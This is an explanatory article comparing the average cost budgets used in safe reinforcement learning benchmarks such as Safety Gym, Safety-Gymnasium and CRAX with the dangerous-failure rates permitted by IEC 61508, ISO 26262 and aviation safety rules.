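# Safe reinforcement learning cost budgets compared with the failure rates of safety-critical systems

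## Two ways of stating how safe a system must be

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also limits how often the program may do something dangerous, and researchers usually state this limit as an average. A simulated robot typically passes if it does something unsafe in an average of no more than 25 time steps per 1,000-step run. Engineers who build railway signals, furnace controls or aircraft flight controls use a different kind of limit. The strictest grade in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, allows less than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours of operation.

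Both figures are limits on danger, but they count different things in different units.

### A robot on a floor with danger zones

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks that the AI company OpenAI released in 2019. In a slightly simplified version of one task, a small robot moves on a flat floor, where one circle marks its goal and other circles mark places it should not go. At every time step, a program reads the robot's sensors and chooses how hard to turn and how fast to drive.

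A policy is the rule the program uses to choose its actions. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it as a mapping from each state (here, the positions and speeds of everything on the floor) to a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from start to finish, which lasts 1,000 steps in Safety Gym. The simulator shuffles the circles before each episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route.

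At each step the simulator also returns a number called the reward. It is positive when the robot moves towards the goal, and the robot gets an additional reward when it arrives. The goal then moves to a new location and the task repeats. Early in training the robot moves roughly at random. The learning algorithm then gradually shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward.

The robot can pass through the circular danger zones, and the quickest way to the goal may cross one. So the simulator also returns a cost at each step, which is 1 if the robot is inside a zone and 0 otherwise. Any step with a non-zero cost is a violation.

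Subtracting a fixed penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward does not guarantee safety. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the release, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind the release, adds that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe robot, while one that is too large may keep the robot from learning anything.

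### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for this kind of problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken, apart from chance. Ray and colleagues use this version:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

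Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\tau$ is one episode, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. The index $t$ counts the steps, and $T$ is the last one. The reward and the cost at step $t$ are $r_t$ and $c_t$. The expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. The cost budget is $d$. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost is at most $d$.

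Many papers multiply later rewards and costs by a discount factor, so that distant steps count for less. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also lists a form of the constraint that divides the total cost by the number of steps, so a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps becomes a limit of 0.025 per step.

Because the budget limits an average, robots that behave very differently can both satisfy it. Suppose one robot clips the edge of a zone in every episode and collects exactly 25 violations each time. A second robot drives perfectly in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside a zone. Both average 25 violations per episode, so both satisfy a budget of 25. Yet the safety probability, the share of episodes with no violation, is zero for the first robot and 97.5% for the second. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement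 learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to expected cost because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose an additional measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

### Other ways to write the constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of safety constraint. Besides expected total cost, three ideas from its list matter for the comparison with engineering standards.

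**A limit on the probability of any violation.** The designer picks a small number $\delta$ and requires

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(c_t > 0 \text{ for at least one } t\big) \le \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, at most one episode in a hundred may contain a violation, and an episode with one unsafe step counts the same as an episode with a thousand. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that many requirements in robotics naturally take this form, since people want to know the chance that the robot hits something during a task. They also note that limiting this probability is not equivalent to limiting expected cost, although a suitable choice of cost can make a limit on expected cost imply a limit on the probability.

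How that works is easy to see when costs are 0 or 1. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and the average of a number that is either 0 or 1 is simply the chance that it is 1. So, as Wachi and colleagues show for visits to unsafe states,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(\text{any violation}\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t}\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(c_t = 1) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big]$$

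A policy with an expected total cost of 0.01 therefore has a violation in at most 1% of its episodes. For a budget of 25, the inequality gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1. A low violation rate also doesn't guarantee a low expected cost. A policy with violations in only 1% of episodes can still have an average cost of 10 if it violates the constraint at every step of those episodes.

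The two measures coincide in one case. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a cost that is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. If the episode ends there, the undiscounted total cost is either 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of failure. This applies to a crash that ends the episode, but not to a robot that rolls across a marked circle and carries on.

Expected total cost is popular mostly because it is convenient. It has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so methods built for one carry over to the other. The probability that any violation occurs is hard to optimise directly, and Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

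**A limit at every step.** Here each step has a limit of its own, $d_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c_t] \le d_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

When costs are 0 or 1, the left side is the chance that the robot is in a zone at step $t$. A limit of 0.025 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to the familiar total of 25, but it rules out a policy that always spends its first 25 steps in a zone. The limit still applies to an average over episodes, so the robot that spends one episode in forty entirely in a zone and avoids zones in the rest also passes.

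**No violation, with probability one.** The strictest form leaves nothing to average:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(c_t = 0 \text{ for every } t\big) = 1$$

Looser versions replace the zero with a small permitted cost at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues say such a rule makes sense for the torque on a robot's joints, the pressure in a chemical reactor, and the distance between two cars. Exceeding a torque limit once can ruin the hardware. They add that these rules are much harder for learning algorithms to satisfy, and that designers often enforce them outside the learning algorithm with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a violation. The CMDP can also express the zero-cost rule, with a budget of $d = 0$, because costs are never negative and so their expected total is zero only if violations have probability zero.

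### What engineers mean by a dangerous failure

IEC 61508 is a standard for functional safety. Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs (IEC, 2004). A sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor is an example of functional safety. Better insulation protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input.

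The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover to clean the blade, a switch cuts the motor and applies a brake. The blade is the hazard, and stopping it is the safety function. *New Requirements of the IEC 61511* (Iddir, 2019), a glossary for a related standard, defines a hazard as a potential source of damage and risk as the probability of that damage combined with its severity. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the system unable to perform the safety function, such as a switch that sticks and lets the motor run with the cover open. A switch that stops the motor for no reason has also failed, but the failure is not dangerous because the worker loses time and is not hurt.

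Engineers use a hazard analysis to determine what the safety function must do. In the example, the blade must stop within one second once the cover has risen 5 mm. They then use a risk assessment to determine how reliably the function must work, which depends on whether the likely injury is a bruise or an amputation and on how often people lift the cover. They express the required reliability as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which corresponds to a band of permitted failure rates. The guide assigns this function SIL 2.

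Dangerous failures can come from worn-out parts, but IEC also lists software errors, human error, and mistakes or omissions in the specification. It acknowledges that in practice nobody can identify every way a complex system could fail or test everything it might do.

Engineers choose the unit for stating reliability according to how the safety function works. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces explanatory text from the IEC, contrasts functions that act only on demand with functions that operate all the time. A chemical plant's protection system acts only when something goes wrong. Fly-by-wire flight controls, which move an aircraft's control surfaces by electrical signal, work continuously, and a dangerous failure in them leads to a hazard unless another safeguard prevents it. According to a companion Omron page, the standard limits the average probability of failure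 per demand for functions that are seldom needed. For frequent or continuous operation, it limits dangerous failures per hour. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) puts the boundary at one demand a year. The blade's interlock acts only on demand, but if workers open the cover every day, its limit is a rate per hour.

That rate is a frequency, like the number of breakdowns per year. The IEC online dictionary entry *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour* (2025) notes that the standard it draws on has dropped the older phrase "average probability of dangerous failure per hour". When failures are very rare, the probability of one within an hour is almost exactly equal to the hourly rate.

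If the robot on the floor has only its policy to keep it out of a real danger zone, the policy acts as a continuous safety function, and a rate per hour is the natural measure. If a separate emergency stop guards the zone, the stop is the safety function, and each approach to the zone is a demand on the stop. A policy that approaches the zone fairly often might then be tolerable if the stop is very reliable.

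### Powers of ten

Rates this small are easier to write as powers of ten. $10^{-2}$ means one divided by ten twice, or 0.01. One failure in a hundred million hours is $10^{-8}$ per hour, and 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is 0.025, or $2.5 \times 10^{-2}$, per step. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so $10^{-8}$ is six orders of magnitude below $10^{-2}$ when both have the same unit. "Per hour" and "per step" are different units, so one rate must be converted to the other's unit before the exponents can be compared. A hundred million hours is about 11,400 years for one machine running day and night, or a little over a year for a fleet of ten thousand.

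### Why anyone compares the two

A cost budget looks like a requirement that an engineer or a regulator could read, and this is partly by design. Ray and colleagues defend constraints by citing established practice in system safety, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. They also describe the threshold as a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system "meaningfully or usefully safer". OpenAI went further and suggested that governments could one day use such measures to create safety standards.

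Taken literally, a cost budget of 25 in 1,000 steps would let a factory robot spend 12 minutes of an eight-hour shift inside zones that its designers marked as dangerous.

The literal reading is not quite fair to the benchmark. Ray and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to a system's human designer, and they describe their environments as inspired by practical problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. In their abstract, they name robots injuring people as an error that should never happen. They did not propose 25 as a tolerable figure for real machinery. But they did propose the constraint as a way to write real safety requirements, and a designer who adopts it must choose a value for $d$. Whether 25 would be lax or absurd depends on whether the circle stands for, say, a wet patch on the floor or the top of a staircase.

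## The budgets that benchmarks set and what they permit

The budget of 25 comes from Ray and colleagues' experiments with existing learning algorithms on Safety Gym. The software contains no budget, so they had to pick one to compare the algorithms. They used $d = 25$ in every constrained run and gave no reason for the choice.

### How Safety Gym tests an algorithm

Safety Gym has 18 benchmark tasks with something unsafe in them. Each task combines one of three robots (a simple point-like one, a car or a four-legged machine called Doggo) with one of three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing a box), and each combination has an easier version and a more cluttered one.

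Ray and colleagues applied the limit of 0.025 per step to training as well as to the finished policy. They divided the total cost of a training run by its number of steps and treated a result of 0.025 or less as a sign that training had roughly kept to the budget. The point robot and the car trained for 10 million steps, so a run exactly at the limit contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

They tested two standard algorithms that ignore cost, called PPO and TRPO, and a "Lagrangian" version of each. The Lagrangian versions subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the cost multiplied by a number $\lambda$, and keep adjusting $\lambda$ as training goes on:

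$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

Here $\hat{J}_C$ is the average total cost of recent episodes and $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty grows while the average is above 25 and shrinks when it falls below 25, so training puts more weight on reward again. A fifth algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), computes the penalty from scratch at every update.

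Across the 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian removed about 97% of plain PPO's cost above the budget but kept only 24% of its reward. TRPO-Lagrangian did slightly better, removing 98% of the excess cost and keeping 33% of the reward. CPO kept 78% of the reward but removed only 41% of the excess cost, so it mostly failed to meet the budget. The Doggo tasks were the hardest. The robot learned to walk and score with plain PPO, but earned essentially no reward with PPO-Lagrangian.

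The measure of excess cost excludes anything below 25. But Ray and colleagues argued that a measure of safety during training should count all cost, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. Under their rules, if two algorithms both meet the budget and earn the same reward, the one with the lower cost over training ranks higher.

### The budgets that followed

Later benchmarks mostly kept the budget of 25. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym, added new robots, a speed-limit task and a library of 16 algorithms, and used a budget of 25 throughout its comparisons. It lists the budget alongside learning rates and batch sizes as a hyperparameter, a setting that a researcher fixes before training. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger toolkit from an overlapping team at Peking University, and its training curves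 include a dashed line at 25 to mark the target cost for a safe policy.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, which makes training much faster. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the default budget is again 25.

There are exceptions. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers algorithms that learn from recordings of earlier runs, without new trial and error. To produce the recordings for the paper's dataset collection, DSRL, the researchers trained policies under a range of budgets, so that the data would contain both cautious and reckless behavior. In two other benchmarks, SafeRL-Kit and GUARD, the target is zero cost.

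| Benchmark | Described by | Cost budget per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Ray and colleagues | 25 in all constrained runs; the software sets none |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Ji and colleagues | 25 |
| OmniSafe | Ji and colleagues | 25 |
| DSRL | Liu and colleagues | Varying, for the policies that produced the data |
| CRAX | Tomilin and colleagues | 25 by default; 15 and 35 in one experiment |
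| SafeRL-Kit and GUARD | | 0 |

In CRAX, the budget stayed at 25 even where episode lengths differed. A robot arm reaching for a target has episodes of 200 steps, and a robot pushing a block has episodes of 2,000. The same budget therefore permits an average cost of 0.125 per step in the reaching task and 0.0125 in the pushing task. Tomilin and colleagues give no reason for 25 either. The most likely explanation is that they wanted their benchmark to resemble earlier ones, since they also used 25 when they trained the same algorithm on a four-legged robot in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium to check that the learning curves looked alike.

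How strict a budget of 25 is also depends heavily on the task. In Safety-Gymnasium, plain PPO averages a cost of 48 when the point robot does the easier goal task, so meeting the budget requires cutting the cost by about half. In the speed-limit task for a simulated humanoid, plain PPO averages 960, because it makes the humanoid run too fast at nearly every step. Meeting the same budget there requires a cut of 97%.

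Algorithms often miss even this target. Ji and colleagues report results for 40 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in 15 of them. In the cluttered version of the goal task with the point robot, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 59.

### What one unit of cost counts

In Safety Gym, a cost of 1 can mean that the robot is inside a hazard, a circular danger zone that has no physical effect on it. It can also mean that the robot is touching a fragile vase, bumping into a pillar, pressing the wrong button or touching a moving object called a gremlin. Ray and colleagues merged all of these into a single signal in their experiments, so a step in which the robot knocks over a vase inside a hazard costs 1, the same as a step in which it grazes the edge of one.

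The cost signal counts steps, not incidents, so a robot that leans on one pillar for 25 steps has the same cost as one that hits 25 different vases for one step each.

The cost also counts only what the designer chose to include. In the easier goal task, the robot can hit a vase on the floor at no cost. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the wider criticism that people who write a cost function by hand may leave out something dangerous, in which case the constraint has only moved the problem of specifying good behavior from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that an algorithm can learn a cost function from human feedback, just as it can learn a reward function. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

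Later benchmarks added more kinds of unsafe step. In Safety-Gymnasium, a running robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever its speed is above a limit, and a robot hand does whenever a certain joint of its forefinger bends more than 10 degrees to either side, although the joint can reach 20. CRAX includes a six-legged robot that must walk while holding some of its feet off the ground, and each time step in which one of those feet touches the floor adds to the cost.

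Some CRAX costs are fractions. For a round hazard in the goal task, the cost at each step is

$$c_t = w \cdot \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{distance from the centre}}{\text{radius}}\Big)$$

where $w$ is a fixed weight. The cost is zero at the edge and rises to $w$ at the centre. If $w$ is 1, a robot halfway between the edge and the centre adds 0.5 per step, and it can stay there for 50 steps before it uses up a budget of 25.

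Steps also vary in length. According to Tomilin and colleagues, the point robot in CRAX takes an action every 0.008 seconds, and the four-legged "ant" takes one every 0.05 seconds. Twenty-five steps therefore last 0.2 seconds for the point robot and 1.25 seconds for the ant.

None of these units is an injury. The closest is probably contact with a moving object, which could stand for a person, but the simulators do not model what the contact does to anyone. A dangerous failure in the engineering sense is not an injury either, because when the blade's interlock fails, nobody gets hurt unless somebody also reaches inside. But engineers set the limit for the interlock after a risk assessment, and the benchmarks include no such assessment for a circle on the floor.

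### What an average of 25 allows

The two robots in the previous section behave very differently, yet both satisfy a budget of 25. A general rule called Markov's inequality shows how far such differences can go. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode. Since costs are never negative, for any positive number $k$,

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge k) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k} \;\le\; \frac{d}{k}$$

The reasoning is short. Episodes with a cost of at least $k$ contribute at least $k \cdot \mathbb{P}(C \ge k)$ to the average, and the other episodes cannot bring the average back down, because their costs are at least zero. With a budget of 25, the inequality gives these limits:

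| Total cost of an episode | Largest share of episodes that can reach it |
|---|---|
| 26 or more | 96% |
| 50 or more | 50% |
| 100 or more | 25% |
| 500 or more | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

Each of these limits is attainable. A policy that incurs a cost of 26 in 25 of every 26 episodes and no cost in the other averages exactly 25, so it meets the budget even though it exceeds 25 in 96% of episodes.

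If costs are whole numbers, setting $k = 1$ gives the same limit on the probability of any violation that the previous section got by summing over steps. Any budget of 1 or more makes this limit uninformative, so budgets of 15, 25 and 35 are compatible with any safety probability. With fractional costs, even a tiny budget may not help. A policy that touches the edge of a hazard in every episode, at a cost of 0.001 per episode, meets a budget of 0.001 but has a safety probability of zero.

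The average cost and the frequency of bad episodes can therefore move in opposite directions, and published results hint at this. In an OmniSafe task where a car drives to a series of goals, Ji and colleagues report an average cost of 21.72 for PPO-Lagrangian, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 32.06. TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher average cost, 26.80, but a standard deviation of 5.64. By the usual rule, only PPO-Lagrangian meets the budget.

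The spread reveals what the average hides. If no result is larger than $M$, then the average of the squared costs is at most $M$ times the average cost. Writing $\mu$ for the average and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, this rearranges to

$$M \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{\mu}$$

For PPO-Lagrangian the right-hand side is about 69, so at least one of the results behind its passing average was more than twice the budget. Most of TRPO-Lagrangian's results were much closer together and slightly over the budget. The OmniSafe figures combine variation between training runs with variation between episodes, so we cannot tell from them how often either car would exceed the budget in practice. But someone choosing between the two cars would want to know that PPO-Lagrangian had a result that high, and they could not learn this from the average alone.

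One way to rule out the bad episodes is to stop each episode when its cost passes the limit. OmniSafe includes methods that do this, and some of them have an average cost of exactly 25.00. This cap limits the worst case, which an average cannot do, but it does not make violations rare. If no episode can cost more than 25 and the average is 25, then every episode used its whole budget.

### How the rankings treat the budget

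Tomilin and colleagues tested plain PPO and seven methods that take cost into account. They trained each method ten times per task from different random starting points and measured the average cost over 128 episodes. The table gives five of their results for the easiest version of the goal task, in which a point robot drives between goals and around hazards.

| Method | How it treats cost | Reward | Cost | Below 25? |
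|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 36.6 | 100.4 | No |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed rate | 27.1 | 10.2 | Yes |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Raises or lowers a penalty during training | 34.3 | 24.9 | Yes |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 33.2 | 24.8 | Yes |
| FOCOPS | Limits how far each update can change the policy, while bounding cost | 37.2 | 25.1 | No |

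Three of the five methods finish within 0.2 of the budget. A Lagrangian method would be expected to do so because of how it adjusts its penalty. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the training settings of PPO-Lagrangian in this task, its average cost stayed between 23.3 and 25.0. The cost can end up far lower in tasks where violating the constraint earns little extra reward, or where a method has trouble learning at all.

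CRAX awards a win to the method with the highest reward among those whose cost is below 25. PPO-Lagrangian wins this task. FOCOPS earned more reward but exceeded the cost limit by 0.1, a difference well within the uncertainty, which is around 5% of the average for this task with ten training runs. PPOCost had less than half the cost of any other method but earned the least reward of those that qualified.

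The scoring therefore gives no credit for reducing cost below 25. In the Safety-Gymnasium tables, Ji and colleagues likewise treat a lower cost as better only when it is above the limit. Neither comparison uses Ray and colleagues' rule for breaking ties in favor of lower cost. In one experiment, Tomilin and colleagues describe policies that stay well under the limit as too conservative because they leave some of the safety budget unused.

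On two of the eight CRAX tasks, the budget has no effect at the lowest difficulty. One requires a humanoid to move forward under a low ceiling, and the other requires a two-legged walker to step around hazards. Plain PPO, the only algorithm compared that does not take cost into account, has an average cost of 20.2 on the humanoid task and 15.0 on the walking task, so both policies are safe under the CRAX definition. PPO also earned more reward than any other method on the humanoid task.

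Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to all three in every task. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered the reward by much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it. One plausible reason is that the first reductions in cost come from changes that sacrifice little reward, such as slightly wider turns, while later ones require the robot to give up whole routes. Three budgets and one algorithm are not enough to say how the trend continues.

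The paper introduces the experiment by noting that safety requirements differ between applications. Self-driving cars face unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors, so perfect safety may be out of reach, while controlling a nuclear reactor leaves no margin for error. But a budget of 15 is only 40% below the default, which is a modest change in difficulty and still far looser than a reactor would need.

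### A specification or a tuning parameter?

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong object that setting a positive budget confuses a specification with a tuning parameter. A specification is what the application requires a system to do. A tuning parameter is a setting that researchers adjust until an experiment gives useful results. If a zone is truly unsafe, the specification is to stay out of it, and a budget of 25 describes only how far an algorithm may fall short of that requirement.

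The benchmark papers give this objection considerable support. Ray and colleagues leave the threshold to the system's human designer, which makes it sound like a specification, but they also call it a hyperparameter. In one sentence, Tomilin and colleagues present their adjustable budget both as a way to impose stricter requirements and as a way to change a task's difficulty. The budget in CRAX stays at 25 even when an episode becomes ten times as long, whereas a real limit on exposure to danger would presumably change.

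The defence of these budgets is that a benchmark exists to rank algorithms, which requires a measurable trade-off between reward and safety. Ray and colleagues included algorithms that ignore cost to show that their tasks are not "trivially" safe, meaning that a robot that does its job well does not automatically avoid the hazards. Tomilin and colleagues wanted tasks that current methods would neither solve immediately nor fail completely.

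In Safety-Gymnasium's harder goal task for the four-legged Doggo, seven of the eight constrained algorithms had an average cost of exactly zero, but their average rewards were all below 0.1, compared with 42 for plain PPO. The robots incurred no cost because they did almost nothing. A benchmark that checked only for zero cost could not distinguish them from one another or from an inactive robot. A benchmark could avoid this problem by ranking the policies that meet a zero budget by reward, but very few of them may have any reward to compare.

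A positive budget is sometimes a reasonable specification. If the circle is a wet patch that slowly wears out the tyres, the owner cares about total time in the patch, and an average over many trips is a sensible way to limit it. The argument from self-driving cars is weaker. If nobody can make a car perfectly safe, it follows only that the designer should reduce the danger as far as is practical, and an algorithm that relaxes its penalty when the cost is below 25 does not do that.

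A budget of 25 is therefore defensible for ranking algorithms, and almost any other number that produced a visible trade-off would have served as well. But "within budget" would be a more accurate label than "safe" for a policy that meets it. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its average cost is below 25, and the word is also attached to the same line on OmniSafe's graphs. Ji and colleagues themselves caution that results from Safety-Gymnasium may not carry over well to complex, safety-critical real-world applications. To turn 25 into a requirement for a real machine, someone would first have to decide what harm a unit of cost stands for and how often that harm would follow.

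## The failure rates that safety standards ask for

IEC 61508 has four grades, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each ten times stricter than the one before. ISO 13849 has five grades for the control systems of machinery, including industrial robots. ISO 26262 has four for road vehicles, and aviation regulators use their own scale.

### The grades in numbers

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains the IEC 61508 bands to engineering students. The aviation figures come from *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the limit for the top grade for road vehicles, Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D. The third column converts each band's upper limit into an average for one machine running continuously.

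| Standard and grade | Permitted failures per hour | Upper limit in plain terms | Permitted failures per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Once in 11 years | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Once in 114 years | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | Once in 1,140 years | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
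| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | Once in 11,400 years | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| ISO 13849, level a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | Once in 14 months | – |
| ISO 13849, level b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Once in 11 years | – |
| ISO 13849, level c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | Once in 38 years | – |
| ISO 13849, level d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Once in 114 years | – |
| ISO 13849, level e | Below $10^{-7}$ | Once in 1,140 years | – |
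| ISO 26262, ASIL D (hardware) | Below $10^{-8}$ | Once in 11,400 years | – |
| Aviation, major | About $10^{-5}$ or less | Once in 11 years | – |
| Aviation, hazardous | About $10^{-7}$ or less | Once in 1,140 years | – |
| Aviation, catastrophic | About $10^{-9}$ or less | Once in 114,000 years | – |

The strictest target in IEC 61508 is the lower limit of the SIL 4 band. Lundteigen writes that engineers regard a target below $10^{-5}$ per demand as unrealistic and look for a redesign instead. She&nbsp;also writes that some industries refuse to use SIL 4 at all. Railway signalling uses it because few other systems could help reduce the risk. The British workplace regulator HSE gives $10^{-9}$ per hour as the lowest failure rate that anyone can claim for a system in continuous or frequent use. IEC 62061, a machinery standard derived from IEC 61508, goes no higher than SIL 3, according to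 Pilz's *IEC 62061*.

HSE also limits the reliability that engineers may claim for equipment that wasn't developed as a safety system. For an ordinary control system, they may claim a rate no lower than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years. If a robot's learned policy counts as an ordinary control system, the same limit applies, and anyone who needs a lower rate has to treat the policy as safety equipment and meet the standard's requirements for it. HSE gives people even less credit. It assumes that an operator who must respond to an alarm fails once in ten demands, or once in a hundred with exceptionally good alarms, instructions and training.

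The limits are less strict than the long periods in the table can make them sound, because manufacturers build many machines. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, uses 9,500 hours as a typical working life for a car's electronics. At $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, about one car in 10,500 would have the failure during that time, or 95 cars in a fleet of a million.

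### From a hazard to a target

IEC 61508 does not prescribe a grade for any particular application, as Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* points out. Its fifth part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes several methods for deriving a grade from the risk, and the choice of method depends on the industry and the circumstances.

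Lundteigen works through the case of a pressurised tank. The hazard analysis finds that the pressure would exceed the tank's design limit about once in five years if nothing intervened. The company can tolerate this once in 10,000 years. The required risk reduction is the ratio of the two frequencies:

$$\frac{1/5}{1/10{,}000} = 2{,}000$$

If one safety function has to provide all of the risk reduction, it may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, which falls in the SIL 3 band. The engineers could instead combine a function that fails once in 100 demands with a different kind of safety device that fails once in 20. Both would then fail together once in 2,000 demands, but only if nothing can disable both at once. Neither design includes a margin for uncertainty in the estimates.

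The calculation depends on the choice of 10,000 years as the limit. Authorities, companies and society at large set such limits, and Lundteigen notes that this is hard because any limit above zero accepts some deaths. The offshore oil and gas industry often uses once in 10,000 years for the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, and a limit ten times stricter for each event that could cause the loss. British practice adds a duty to keep reducing risk below the limit until the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

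For cars, ISO 26262 uses a grid instead of the division. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries the victim may not survive). They rate exposure, the likelihood of the situation in which the failure would be dangerous, from E1 to E4. They rate controllability from C1, where a driver can easily prevent the harm, to C3, where hardly anyone can. The grades in the grid that Lohn reprints match the sum of the three digits: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower needs no ASIL. An airbag that inflates for no reason is an ASIL D hazard, while losing the rear lights on both sides is ASIL A. Lohn expects automation to push some systems into higher grades, because a passenger cannot correct the car's mistakes.

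The aviation figure has a more surprising history, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all such faults together. Analysing every hazard jointly proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

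$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

All three inputs were round numbers, and the third was chosen for convenience. The FAA keeps the resulting limit because aircraft designed with it, together with other rules, have had an acceptable safety record. It treats the limit as approximate and may accept a calculated rate up to three times higher.

### What a target applies to

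A SIL applies to a safety function and all the equipment that performs it, so the SIL for the blade's interlock covers the switch, the electronics and the brake together. The aviation limit applies to a failure condition, which the FAA defines by its effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The loss of all flight control is one failure condition, no matter how many combinations of broken parts could cause it.

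Individual parts can therefore be much less reliable than the target. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which may go unnoticed for more than one flight. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is already present, the second part can fail at about $10^{-6}$ per hour and the combination will still meet the target of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

Multiplying failure probabilities in this way requires at least two parts. Aviation rules also require at least two, because they don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. If regulators counted a wrong action by a learned policy as a failure, they would have to reject any design in which one such action could destroy the aircraft, even if the policy's measured failure rate were below $10^{-9}$.

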